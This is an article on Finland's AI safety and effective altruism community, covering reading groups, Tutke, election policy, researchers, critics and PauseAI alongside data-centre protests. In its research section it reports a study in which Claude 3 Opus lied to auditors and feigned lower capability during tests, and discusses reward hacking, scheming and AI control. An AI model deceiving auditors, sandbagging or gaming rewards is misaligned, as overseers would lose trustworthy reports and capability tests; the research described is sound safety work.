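# PauseAI Finland and the AI safety and effective altruism community in Finland

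## Effective altruism and AI safety study groups in Finland

A small number of people in Finland work or campaign on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Some now belong to Tutke (Turvallisen tekoälyn keskus, the Finnish Center for Safe AI), a non-profit expert network established in 2024. The least documented part of this community is the Finnish activity of PauseAI, an international campaign to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

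Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. The harm could come from misuse (someone builds a weapon with a model's help), from conflict between states racing for an advantage, or from loss of human control. Loss of control, which newcomers tend to find the strangest of these, could result from how developers train AI systems. They search for a program that scores well on tests, but the tests cover only some of the situations the program will meet. On harder tasks, it is also harder to tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. A system can therefore pass its tests and still behave in ways nobody wanted, and a more powerful system can do more damage. The most extreme form of catastrophic risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. AI safety is the research and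 policy work meant to prevent such outcomes.

Effective altruists worked on other causes before AI. An early inspiration was the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child should also give money to save a distant one. The movement compares causes by how much is at stake, how few people already work on them and how far extra effort would help. In the 2010s, AI risk ranked very high on the first two criteria, because extinction would also mean no future generations, and hardly anyone was working to reduce the risk. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) brought the case to a wider public. People inside and outside the movement continued to disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone can do much about it.

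Many people meet these arguments in a reading group. Participants read a few articles or chapters chosen by an organiser each week, then meet in a small group for an hour or two with a facilitator who keeps the discussion moving rather than lecturing. Karla Still, then the head of Effective Altruism Finland (EA Finland), described its introductory programme in *EA Finland Annual Report 2024 (+spring 2025 updates)* (2025) as a reading group lasting four to eight weeks, with much the same reading as the movement's handbook. These groups cost almost nothing to run, and last term's participants can lead the next one. They suit people who like to read and argue, who in Finland have mostly been students and graduates.

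### From transhumanists to a national association

Finns who took far-future technology seriously had their own groups before effective altruism existed. Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's *EA Finland* (2023), a history by one of the organisers, goes back to the Finnish Transhumanist Association of the early 2000s, whose members hoped to extend human abilities through technology. Two of the first Finnish effective altruists, Kaj Sotala and Mikko Hemmi, heard of the movement through LessWrong, a web forum on rationality where users regularly discussed the danger of advanced AI. Concern about AI was therefore probably part of Finnish effective altruism from the beginning.

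In 2013 the group founded EA Finland as a national association and EA Helsinki as a student association at the University of Helsinki. Three to ten people came to each monthly meetup. The group also organised a panel with a member of parliament. One visitor, who was writing a philosophy textbook for upper secondary schools, gave the movement two pages in it. The associations later stopped holding formal meetings as members turned to finding jobs and finishing doctorates.

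In 2018 a visitor, Charlie Rogers-Smith, urged people at a Finnish meeting to restart the university group. Onni Aarne, a first-year computer science student, took it on because nobody else would. Aarne ran nearly everything for two years, sometimes coming up with discussion questions on the tram to the venue. About ten people came to the meetings on the first Thursday of each month. Several were Aarne's friends from a single group chat, which helps explain why the Finnish group leans so heavily towards computer science. Some beginners found the discussions hard to follow.

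The pandemic helped EA Helsinki. Meetings moved to the chat service Discord, a career club became a support group, and weekly online working sessions, an idea from EA Estonia, turned attendees into organisers. In spring 2021 the group ran its first eight-week introductory course, which 34 people completed. When the group divided up responsibilities that year, four of the twelve people who took one on had come straight from the course.

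In the winter of 2022, eight of roughly twenty active organisers joined AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course from the EA group in Cambridge. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) The course took each of them five to seven hours a week, and Hyvärinen recalls that the group organised significantly less during that time. This was one reason the group applied for funding. It received a grant in April 2022, and in May four people, including Hyvärinen and Still, began paid part-time work for EA Finland. By early 2023, the organisers' chat had 45 members, about 30 of them active every week, and new groups had started in Kuopio, Lappeenranta, Jyväskylä and Turku.

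### Staff, money and numbers

In 2023 the association had three employees, about 35 volunteers and five active local groups, and its members ran nine projects, including a course on AI safety. In mid-February 2024 funding cuts reduced the staff from the equivalent of 2.4 full-time employees to 0.6. Despite the cuts, Still tried to match the previous year's numbers but fell short. The number of people who finished the introductory programme fell by 34%, career advising sessions fell by 18%, and the number of volunteer projects fell from nine to zero. She also spent more than 100 hours planning projects and writing applications that received no funding.

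A modest but fairly steady community remained. Between 2021 and 2024, 204 people completed a Finnish introductory programme, about fifty a year. In the autumn of 2024, EA Finland accepted 33 people to a five-week version, and 27 completed it. The main chat had 389 members, and the annual retreat drew more than 30 people for the first time. In a survey of members, average satisfaction with the community rose from 7.1 to 8.0, but only 41 people chose to answer, and satisfied members are likely to be over-represented among them. Of those 41, 64% were men and 92% were studying at a university or had a degree.

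Still's published highlights count graduates and advising sessions but don't break these down by cause, so it is hard to say how much of this work concerned AI. Only one highlight is directly about AI. In 2024 EA Finland took on its first conscript doing civilian service instead of military service, and Still credits the placement with boosting the effort to build an AI safety field in Finland.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, a grant-maker within the movement, funded EA Finland from February to August 2025. That spring, EA Finland tried weekend crash courses in place of the longer reading group, mainly to see whether they would scale better. According to Still's announcement, she would step down in August and Xylix Pelttari would succeed her.

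### The AI safety courses

The first Finnish attempt at technical training was a bootcamp held at Aalto University from 16 to 26 August 2022. It was a local substitute for a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, which Aayush Kucheria, a member of Aalto's EA group, had wanted to attend but could not because of a visa problem. Kucheria's *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection* (2023) describes the Aalto bootcamp. Kucheria thought that the group had plenty of people interested in AI safety, but that most lacked the skills to get hired in it.

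The bootcamp had no teacher. Participants worked side by side for about seven hours a day over nine days, each following a flexible curriculum, and explained things to one another. AI safety itself was covered on one day, when the independent researcher Joel Pyykkö gave a primer on AI risk and led a discussion, which together took nearly four hours. Kucheria advertised four to six places to make the course look selective. Sixteen people applied, he accepted nine, eight came and five finished. Some participants liked the freedom, but others complained that everyone was soon doing something different, which made it little better than studying alone. Kucheria had decided beforehand to count the bootcamp a success if one participant was working in AI safety within a year to eighteen months, but he published too early to know whether that would happen.

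A more ambitious course followed in the summer of 2025. EA Finland and Tutke backed the six-week Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, which two Aalto students organised on a month's notice. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) According to the organisers' paper, *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, the first five weeks were online and followed ARENA, a demanding programming curriculum for would-be safety researchers. One of the organisers, who had taken ARENA, did the teaching. After each block of study, the students had a day to catch up and discuss two short readings on research strategy. In a writing workshop, they invented a story in which AI causes a disaster, then worked backwards to properties of a model that someone could have measured in time. In the sixth week, everyone met in a classroom at Aalto to work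 on research projects.

About 80 people applied. After interviews and a coding test, the organisers made thirteen offers, and they report a cohort of twelve. Lodging, food, computing and small expenses cost €9,300, not including travel support and some late salaries. The American foundation Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money just before the final week. The organisers write that roughly half the cohort is now active in AI safety, some full-time and some part-time. That is a good figure for such a cheap course, but the organisers had chosen applicants who already had a fairly clear path into the field, and nobody tracked the rejected applicants for comparison. It is also weak evidence about Finland, because the students lived in time zones up to sixteen hours apart and most of the course was online.

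The next course was for people more interested in law and politics than in code. From 1 October to 1 December 2025 a researcher at VTT, the Finnish state's technical research centre, taught a course on AI governance in Helsinki, again with Tutke as partner. It followed the structure of a reading seminar from BlueDot, a British organisation that runs AI safety courses. In VTT's *AI Governance Seminar 2025, Helsinki* the organiser lists five themes:

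- the hopes that drive the pursuit of AGI
- the social, economic and environmental burden of building and using frontier AI
- the dynamics behind geopolitical relations and government decisions
- the strengths and limits of existing national and international regulation
- proposals for governing future systems

This is much broader than the argument about loss of control, and a student could take most of it seriously without believing that AI might end humanity.

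In 2026, Effective Altruism Finland, Tutke and the student club AaltoAI put on a lecture series called Accelerating Blind at Aalto University. In *Catastrophic Risks from AI*, Vili Kohonen of Tutke was to survey the most severe dangers, from misuse to misalignment, and the evidence for them. Mia Hopman of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, was then to cover scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues its own aims, and how to detect it. Aarne, who by then specialised in policy on computing power, had *AI and Concentration of Power*, on how advanced AI could give a few people or institutions a great deal of control. *AI Arms Races*, by Tutke's director, Hemmi, drew on nuclear deterrence and arms control for ways to keep competition between major powers from turning into war. *The Future in AI*, the revived AaltoAI's first event, had featured speakers from the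 AI company Silo AI and the delivery company Wolt, so the club was a sensible partner for reaching future engineers whom a reading group on altruism may never attract. The organisers have published no attendance figures for the lectures, and VTT gives none for the governance course.

AI was much less visible at the movement's own gathering, the EA Summit, held on 28 February 2026 at Arcada University of Applied Sciences in Helsinki with support from the international Centre for Effective Altruism. Newcomers needed no prior knowledge, according to the registration form. The early, still incomplete programme in *EA Summit* listed the author and activist Risto Isomäki among the speakers, and included talks on animal activism, where a donated euro does the most good, and careers in operations. None of the listed talk titles mentioned AI.

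Helsinki Rationalish is an informal group for readers of LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, and for people who like some parts of effective altruism. It listed eleven meetups between January 2023 and September 2025.

### An organiser who stayed unconvinced

The courses are based on the hope that technically able people who read the arguments will come to share the worry about AI. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), Hyvärinen described trying for years to understand her friends' fear of AI without coming to share it, although she seemed like an ideal candidate. She had a master's degree in computer science, five years of paid work in machine learning and a central role in EA Finland.

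At first she avoided the question by telling people that she had not read enough, then that she was not talented enough to work on the problem, then that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, were more pressing. This last excuse bothered her once she noticed that she found existential risks plausible only in fields she knew nothing about. In 2021 she finished *Superintelligence* and took AI risk less seriously afterward, because of passages such as one on borrowing values from AIs that aliens might have built elsewhere in the multiverse. She liked *Human Compatible* far better. It persuaded her that researchers could approach the problem sensibly, though it still seemed remote from any method she knew.

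Then she took AGI Safety Fundamentals. She pointed out that five people discussing five texts in ninety minutes get about three minutes per person per text. She also caught herself performing by using the right slang and making the expected assumptions, and after each session she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. When she asked friends in Finland what they had read before they were convinced, they usually answered that they had always thought the subject important. *Superintelligence* had put her off, but three people on the course who had worked in machine learning before they turned to safety all named it as a deep influence.

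Some of her doubts were technical. People who wrote about AI risk seldom told her where a future system's training data would come from or how accurate it would have to be, and she was fairly sure that deep learning, the method behind today's models, would not lead to AGI by itself. In the comments, Otto Barten, a reader who was convinced of the risk, got her to estimate it. She gave perhaps a 1% chance of AGI within a hundred years, a 99% chance that it would then outperform teams of humans, and an 80% chance that the resulting superintelligence would destroy humanity. Together, these imply a risk of about 0.8%, which is low almost entirely because of the first estimate. Barten thought that estimate was overconfident. Hyvärinen answered that when a doctor feels whether a patient's joint moves normally, nobody records what the doctor's hands pick up, so no model can learn from it. Barten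 replied that a system with general intelligence could collect such data itself, as a medical student does.

Hyvärinen's 1% forecast, made before the release of ChatGPT, now looks poor. By the summer of 2025, the alignment bootcamp's organisers could count on language models to give students significant help with hard technical material when the teacher was busy. Her other complaints do not depend on that forecast. She wanted more attention to dangers short of superintelligence, which the 2025 governance course partly addresses. She disliked people answering questions with links. She also felt that neither answer about AI risk was safe for her. If the risk was real, almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, and if it was not, a movement that prided itself on careful reasoning had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it. Her friends assured her that she would be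 welcome whatever she concluded, at least unless she started actively working against AI safety.

It also made no sense to her that an intelligent system would pick up human values as a by-product of becoming good at something else, and it annoyed her that a popular online course from her own university suggested it would. She didn't understand why people in AI safety thought anyone could build a safe system. One reader took this to mean that the risk must be high and the situation perhaps hopeless. She replied that she thought the problem was hard but not impossible.

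Most replies were warm, and some conceded a good deal. Richard Ngo, who designed the Cambridge course, found neither book very persuasive and guessed that Hyvärinen remained unconvinced because her standard of rigour was unusually high. He also rewrote a passage of the curriculum after she objected that it described an AI as deceiving its human evaluators, when she thought they had just misjudged the images. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, advised her to work on something else and not to feel bad about having no view. Another reader disagreed, saying that if she kept going, she would either uncover assumptions that the field had failed to explain or find a real flaw in its argument, and that either would be useful. Hyvärinen said she was not ready to give up.

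## Tutke and the Finnish researchers who write about catastrophic AI risk

Mikko Hemmi, one of the first Finnish effective altruists, now directs Tutke, the expert network that helped put on the bootcamp, the governance course and the lecture series. Tutke began in 2024, in response to what its members saw as a growing need for work on safe AI in Finland. It describes itself in the event announcement *Finland's AI Decisions 2027* (2026) as an interdisciplinary, non-profit network of researchers, policymakers and technology professionals. It aims to spread scientific understanding of how to develop AI safely and to support research and regulation in the area. Tutke names no funders in its event announcements. It also gives no membership figure there, so its size is hard to judge. The same few people keep appearing as its speakers.

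One of its events was for people who build or buy AI systems. Tutke and Root Signals advertised *Evaluating and Controlling LLMs* as an evening in Helsinki on testing and controlling large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Olli Järviniemi of Tutke, who was about to join the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was to speak for forty minutes on highlights from the field of evaluations. Root Signals, which sells companies tools for measuring how their language models behave, had another forty minutes on steering LLMs. Forty-six people had signed up, and four places were left. The pairing makes sense because a firm that wants its customer-service bot to stick to the facts and a researcher who fears that a model may hide its intentions both need to know how a model behaves when nobody is reading every answer.

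Tutke's main policy work is a set of 15 recommendations for the parliamentary election of spring 2027. It planned to launch them on the evening of 7 October 2026 at Oodi, Helsinki's central library. Anna Katariina Wisakanto was to open the event and Vili Kohonen was to present the recommendations, followed by an hour-long panel discussion on Finland and the development of AI. These details come from Tutke's advance announcement, which doesn't confirm that the launch took place. The announcement didn't include the recommendations or the panellists' names.

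Their content matters a good deal, because a Finnish government has few direct ways to influence frontier AI. No Finnish company trains frontier models, so a national licence for developers would apply to nobody. Ministers could argue for stricter rules in the European Union, which regulates the largest models under its AI Act. They could also fund safety research, or prepare hospitals, banks and power companies for AI-assisted attacks. A politician could support such preparations without believing that AI might ever escape human control, but supporting a treaty to limit frontier development would require a much stronger view of the danger.

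### What the parties propose

On 16 October 2026, nine days after the planned launch, the Greens (Vihreät) published a 14-point programme on AI, *Ihminen ensin* ("People First"). It calls AI that has escaped human control, along with autonomous weapons, a genuine existential threat to humanity, and concludes that both national and international regulation are necessary. In one sentence of the programme, a parliamentary party adopted the claim that Finnish reading groups have argued over for a decade. There is no evidence that Tutke was responsible. The party is unlikely to have written 14 points in nine days, and its members could have met the idea in many places.

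The rest of the programme is mostly about other things. *Vihreät esittää 14 keinoa tekoälyn riskien hallintaan* (2026), a report in the Green online magazine Verde, highlights measures including a basic income, shorter working hours, stronger copyright and a minister for AI and technology. Data centres would get access to the national grid only if new emission-free generation matched their consumption. At the launch, the MP Mari Holopainen listed threats to privacy, copyright, the funding of the welfare state and, finally, the existence of humanity. The two academics who gave opening talks spoke about productivity at work and the flood of second-rate scientific articles.

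The order of Holopainen's list is understandable, given what the party thinks voters will notice first. By the Greens' figures, income taxes and compulsory social contributions make up about 65% of the revenue that pays for the welfare state, so a large loss of jobs would quickly become a budget crisis. The party also wants a person to make any decision to refuse someone a benefit, but would allow more automation for approvals. Most of these proposals would be worth debating even if loss of control were impossible. The proposed minister would probably help Tutke most. The Greens complain that responsibility for AI is scattered across many ministries, and a small network could brief one minister more easily than a dozen officials.

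Other parties have concentrated on growth and crime. The parliamentary group of the National Coalition, the prime minister's party, published an AI report on 30 June 2026. According to Demokraatti's *Kokoomus kriminalisoisi tekoälyn haitallisen käytön* (2026), the group asked the government to look into criminalising fraud with cloned voices, AI-made false identities and the use of deepfakes to influence elections. These forms of misuse are far smaller in scale than the disasters Tutke is worried about.

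The Centre Party's November 2025 policy (Keskusta 2025) has chapters on companies, productivity, skills and data centres. In a draft resolution for spring 2026, *Kaikki suomalaiset on pidettävä mukana tekoälykehityksessä* (Keskusta 2026), the party urged Finland to wake up without delay to the opportunities and threats of AI. Its first example was an opportunity: the municipality of Konnevesi had cut the handling time for private-road grants from months to a few days. On 22 May 2026 Fingo, an umbrella group for Finnish development organisations, issued *Politiikkamuistio* (Fingo 2026), a memo on the treaties, guidelines and laws that govern AI. It includes recommendations on how AI should be developed, governed and used.

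Specialists at Teknologiateollisuus, the technology industry's federation, reviewed five parties' new programmes in *Puolueet löysivät tekoälyn, mutta kuka johtaisi teknologiapolitiikkaa?* (2026). They found rare agreement on funding research and innovation, but complained that no party had said who should lead technology policy, although the Greens had proposed a minister for it three days earlier. The federation wants leadership so that Finland can make better use of the technology. Tutke's reason is different, but both would gain from having somebody in charge.

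### From Sotala's survey to current research

Kaj Sotala was writing about catastrophic AI risk long before Finnish parties had AI programmes. In 2015 he and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence. It sorts them into three groups: actions by society, such as regulating research or giving up the technology; external constraints on a system, such as confining it so that it has little contact with the world; and designing the system to have the right goals. The survey predates modern language models, and much of its technical detail is dated, but later Finnish researchers still work on versions of all three approaches.

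Sotala no longer works in the field professionally. He did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which did much to start the study of AI risk, and at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk in London. He now makes a living as an emotion coach and newsletter writer, and comments on AI in online forums. In early 2025 he leaned towards thinking that general AI was decades or more away. His main reason was self-driving cars. After an American robot-car contest in 2007, many people thought only some engineering remained, but making the cars reliable took well over a decade. He also gave four leading models a simple sliding-square puzzle, and each made an illegal move.

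That summer he read an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a different kind of AI, which learns more like a brain does, could arrive with little warning and be much harder to align than language models. Sotala wrote that Byrnes was obviously correct and that he had been "lulled into a false sense of safety with the way LLMs are". He had stopped thinking about other designs because everyone around him was talking about language models. His two positions are compatible, since one concerns when general AI will come and the other what it will be like. The puzzle tested early 2025 models and is poor evidence about later ones. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on how well language models solve puzzles, but it does depend on someone finding the other design.

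Järviniemi, who has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Turku, has looked for deceptive behaviour in existing language models. He and Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic published *Uncovering Deceptive Tendencies in Language Models* in 2024. They built a simulated company in which a model, Claude 3 Opus, worked as an assistant on ordinary office tasks, and they introduced situations in which it might deceive without being told to. In some, the model lied to auditors about what it had done. In others, it pretended to be less capable than it was when its abilities were tested.

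This is good evidence that a model trained to be honest can deceive people without being told to. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens in real offices, because the researchers picked the situations and tested a model from early 2024. Pretending to be incapable is the more troubling result, since governments and companies rely on capability tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Järviniemi also specialises in AI control, a current approach similar to the external constraints in Sotala's survey. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its users and try to set up checks that would catch it.

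Kohonen works on the third family, trying to shape what a model is like inside. He is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and Tutke's technical expert, and he helped organise the 2025 alignment bootcamp. In *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* and his comments on other people's posts, he often returns to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its trainers wanted. He thinks developers are partly responsible for this. A model that honestly fails to solve a problem gets no reward, so training teaches it to keep trying anything that might score. Persistence is useful, but Kohonen argues that a model should also be able to say it has done its best, explain what it tried, and be rewarded for that. He finds it "pretty crazy" that developers still don't offer this option when the problem has been known for so long.

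Under Kohonen's proposal, a model rewarded for giving up may learn to do so too early, so someone has to tell honest failure from lack of effort. A small reward would make this less likely, but the model would then get more reward by cheating again. The proposal therefore needs a fairly good judge of effort, which is hard to build for tasks that people struggle to check.

Kohonen also doubts that the market will keep dangerous systems out of use. When another forum user argued that companies would avoid opaque, hard-to-steer AI because it would not sell, Kohonen answered that social media companies had deployed opaque recommendation algorithms very successfully, despite the harm to society. In a discussion of how many years of research alignment might need, he thought the estimates were too uncertain to be worth refining, but that alignment work almost certainly had to go faster or, preferably,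 that development should pause. Kohonen is one of Tutke's main speakers, and this view is close to PauseAI's central demand, but he gave it in a comment thread and it is not evidence that Tutke as a body shares it.

### Estimating the risk and limiting the chips

Wisakanto has worked on how to estimate such dangers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which she wrote as lead author with Joe Rogero, Avyay Casheekar and Richard Mallah, applies a method from nuclear power and aerospace to AI. An engineer assessing a reactor traces the chains of events that could end in an accident and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. In the paper's version, assessors start from an AI system's abilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, and trace how these could lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands and write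 down the evidence and assumptions behind each.

Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no such record of highly capable AI escaping human control, so the numbers at the most important steps will be judgements. Hyvärinen's estimate of 0.8% had the same weakness. Wisakanto's method can't remove that uncertainty, but it makes the guess that matters easier to find and argue about than most public statements about the probability of doom do.

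Onni Aarne studies how governments could regulate AI through computer chips. He revived the Helsinki student group in 2018 and now, according to Effective Altruism Finland, leads research on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI. Code is easy to copy and hide, but advanced chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so they are one of the few parts of AI development that a state can count. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building mechanisms into chips that would help governments enforce rules on their use. They noted that many chips already have some of the necessary security features, and argued that the scheme needs neither secret monitoring of users nor back doors. The features would have to withstand attack by a state that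 owned the chips and had years to take them apart.

Hemmi compared AI with nuclear weapons in his lecture on arms races, and a briefing paper from FIIA, the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, makes a similar case at more length. The paper argues that an unrestrained race in AI will spread unsafe technology faster, and that the taboo on nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped to establish, is a model for making dangerous AI development morally unacceptable. It also suggests that AI needs expert communities like those that supplied the knowledge behind nuclear safeguards. The comparison is weakest for inspections, because inspectors can measure uranium, but a dangerous model may look much like a harmless one from outside the data centre. Aarne's chip-based approach would partly fill this gap if the hardware could be made secure enough.

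None of these researchers currently works for a Finnish employer. Aarne works for an American think tank and Wisakanto for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, also American. Kohonen's centre is in London, and Järviniemi was leaving Tutke for the British government's institute. Finland has produced several people specialist organisations want to hire, and Tutke gives some of them a way to contribute at home. But their main jobs are with other organisations, and a network that depends on them may find it hard to follow a Finnish bill through months of committee hearings.

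### The case against talking about extinction

Salla Westerstrand, Rauli Westerstrand and Jani Koskinen think that talking about AI as an existential threat does damage. In *Talking existential risk into being* (2024), they examine what they call the existential threat argument: that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could lead to human extinction unless someone controls it. They ask whether the argument deserves its influence in companies and governments.

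Their method comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He argues that a person who seriously asserts something makes three claims, any of which listeners may challenge: that the statement is true, that the speaker means it sincerely, and that it is right to say and act on it, given norms the people affected could accept. When all three claims stand up to open discussion, people can reach a real agreement. Habermas calls talk strategic when speakers mainly want to get their way.

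Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen fault the existential threat argument on its scientific basis, sincerity and moral legitimacy. They conclude that it risks turning AI development into a strategic game that serves the economic interests of a few, at the expense of ethical AI that is good for everyone. The charge of insincerity is understandable, because a company that warns that its product may end the world also advertises how powerful the product is, and may hope that the resulting rules will suit large companies better than small ones.

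To answer critics who question whether their claims are true, people who worry about catastrophe need only show that superhuman AI is likely enough to justify precautions, not that it is inevitable. Since 2024, its possibility has become much harder to dismiss. The critics have a stronger case against the further step from a capable system to extinction, which no experiment has shown. Järviniemi's deceptive office assistant is evidence for one part of that step, but the other parts still rest on argument.

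As for sincerity, a speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they cannot make it false. A wish to promote the AI industry is also a poor explanation for the warnings of the Finns described here. Sotala was writing about the danger years before there was a large industry to promote, and Kohonen would prefer the industry to pause. In the 2026 lecture on concentration of power, Aarne took up nearly the same fear as the critics.

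Critics also claim that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm that is already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The Greens' programme fits this pattern, as it covers discrimination, job losses and loss of control. But the experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read headlines. The critics could still be right about governments, because a ministry has a limited number of officials, and working on one danger leaves them less time for others.

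## PauseAI and street protest against AI in Finland

PauseAI tries to persuade the general public, often through street protests, while most of the Finns described so far try to persuade students, officials or other researchers. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore existential risk. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. Otto Barten, who disputed Hyvärinen's 1% estimate in 2022, sits on its board.

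In its charter, PauseAI (2026) asks developers to stop work on the most capable AI until countries have adopted safety rules that bind everyone. It wants to give legislation time to catch up and to stop a handful of developers from making the decisions in private. The pause would be temporary, and a Finnish hospital could keep using the AI it already has. No single government can grant the demand, because such rules would need at least the United States and China to agree. Campaigners in a small country can only press their own government to support an agreement.

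### How a national group starts

PauseAI is a federation whose smallest unit is the local group, an informal gathering of people in a city or country. A new group needs approval from the lead of its national chapter or from PauseAI's organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter is a more formal body that has shown it can run long campaigns and keep a core team together. It gets more support than a local group and carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

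A national PauseAI group typically has its own website and legal entity. Its members coordinate the local groups, organise national events, lobby politicians and talk to journalists, and in most countries they are all volunteers. In its guide, PauseAI offers national groups small grants, posters, coaching and online tools for signing up volunteers. In return, it expects them to follow the international strategy, adapted to their country. The grants can't be very big, since PauseAI had raised $715,000 in total by December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

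Starting a group takes little more than a message on PauseAI's Discord server, an email to the international team, a logo and a flyer. PauseAI advises founders to look for members in effective altruism and AI safety groups, both of which exist in Finland.

There seems to be no public record of PauseAI Finland: no founding date, organiser, legal form, protest, petition, contact with members of parliament or press coverage. Two lists of national chapters from the first half of 2026, PauseAI's own and Longterm Wiki's, include Sweden but not Finland. A group could still exist, because both lists are several months old and would not include a few people meeting informally in Helsinki.

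Finnish newspapers have given some coverage to protests abroad. Cedar News' *Nyt tuli jäätävä ennuste siitä, mihin tekoäly pystyy jo ensi vuonna* (2026) relayed a November 2026 story in the tabloid Ilta-Sanomat about a march against AI in London. This was probably the march that the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı covered in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. In that march, PauseAI led several hundred people from the BBC to Downing Street. A Finn who wanted to join a similar protest at home would have had trouble finding anyone to contact.

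### The march against data centres

Finns held street protests in the autumn of 2026 against the data centres used to run AI. In September, Google announced that it would invest €13 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland, and the government celebrated the deal. Less than two months later, the company had to halt work on sites near Muhos and Otanmäki. According to The Break—Down's *Finland's Data Centre Protests* (2026), it had illegally felled as many as 400,000 trees there without completing environmental impact assessments.

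The first protests were small. On 12 October, about 100 people stood outside Google's Helsinki office for an hour, according to Helsinki Times' *Protesters gathered outside Google's Helsinki office over data centre projects* (2026). The environmental group Luontoliitto organised the protest. On Saturday 7 November, well over a thousand people marched from the Helsinki railway square past the same office to Parliament.

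The organisers put the Helsinki crowd at about 1,500, while the police estimated 1,300 at its peak and described the march as peaceful. Both figures come from Laakkonen's *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* (2026), a report for the Finnish news agency STT. People also protested in Tampere, Turku, Oulu and Jyväskylä. *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssi datakeskuksia vastaan* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Tiedonantaja, gives a total of about 3,000 for the whole country. Sommer Ackerman of Luontoliitto told STT that about 500 people protested in Tampere and 150 in Oulu. With the organisers' figure for Helsinki, this leaves about 850 for all the other towns, so the total is possible but may be a little high.

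The marchers' main demand was a freeze on data-centre projects until Finland regulates them better. They also wanted national coordination of permits, a limit on the total number of data centres, heavy sanctions for companies that destroy nature, and protection against electricity shortages and price rises. Some placards called for an end to forest destruction. According to Kaleva's *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* (2026), another placard called Finland the land of thousands of data scams, a play on its nickname, the land of a thousand lakes.

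None of these demands concerned catastrophic risk. Nor did STT name PauseAI among the organisers, who were:

- Luontoliitto, whose youth policy group Ackerman coordinates
- Datakeskukset kuriin ("Rein in the Data Centres"), a citizens' initiative
- the forest campaign Metsäliike
- Elokapina, the Finnish branch of Extinction Rebellion
- Aseistakieltäytyjäliitto, a union of conscientious objectors
- the left-wing group Emilia
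- Maan ystävät, the Finnish Friends of the Earth

Some of the marchers may have been afraid of losing control of AI, but they were marching for something else.

PauseAI and the Finnish marches come closest to common ground in Stop Dirty Data Centres, the European campaign that the marches belonged to. Its representatives wanted to keep democracy from "being taken hostage" by big technology companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026), a Bloomberg report. InternetUA's *У кількох країнах Європи відбулися протести проти будівництва дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that they asked for a pause in construction until people had decided democratically how to make AI and data centres serve people and the planet. PauseAI also wants a pause and objects to a few companies deciding for everybody.

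But the two movements see AI quite differently. Sakari Bister, an organiser of Datakeskukset kuriin, told The Break—Down that data centres are going up "for almost no real value" and pointed to experts who expect the AI bubble to burst. PauseAI campaigns because it expects AI to become extremely powerful. If Bister is right, there is not much to pause, but if PauseAI is right, a burst bubble would be a welcome delay and the 400,000 trees are a minor part of the problem.

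A freeze on data centres could slow AI development slightly, because companies need them to train and run their models. But a freeze in Finland alone would probably send the projects to another country, and a law to protect forests would apply to data centres whether or not they train frontier models. Aarne's proposals for governable chips target the same bottleneck far more precisely. Google could also meet most of the marchers' demands by building on old industrial land, completing its assessments and paying for new power generation, and frontier development would then continue as before.

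The protests continued after November. Greta Thunberg took the ferry to Turku on 4 December to join one planned for Finland's Independence Day on 6 December, according to The New Finland's *Greta Thunberg arrives in Finland for Independence Day data centre protest* (2026).

### Stockholm on 5 December

The day before that protest, PauseAI's Swedish chapter demonstrated in Stockholm. According to Johansson (2026), *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus*, up to 800 people gathered at Medborgarplatsen square to protest against the speed of AI development. They demanded that Sweden's new government do more to control it.

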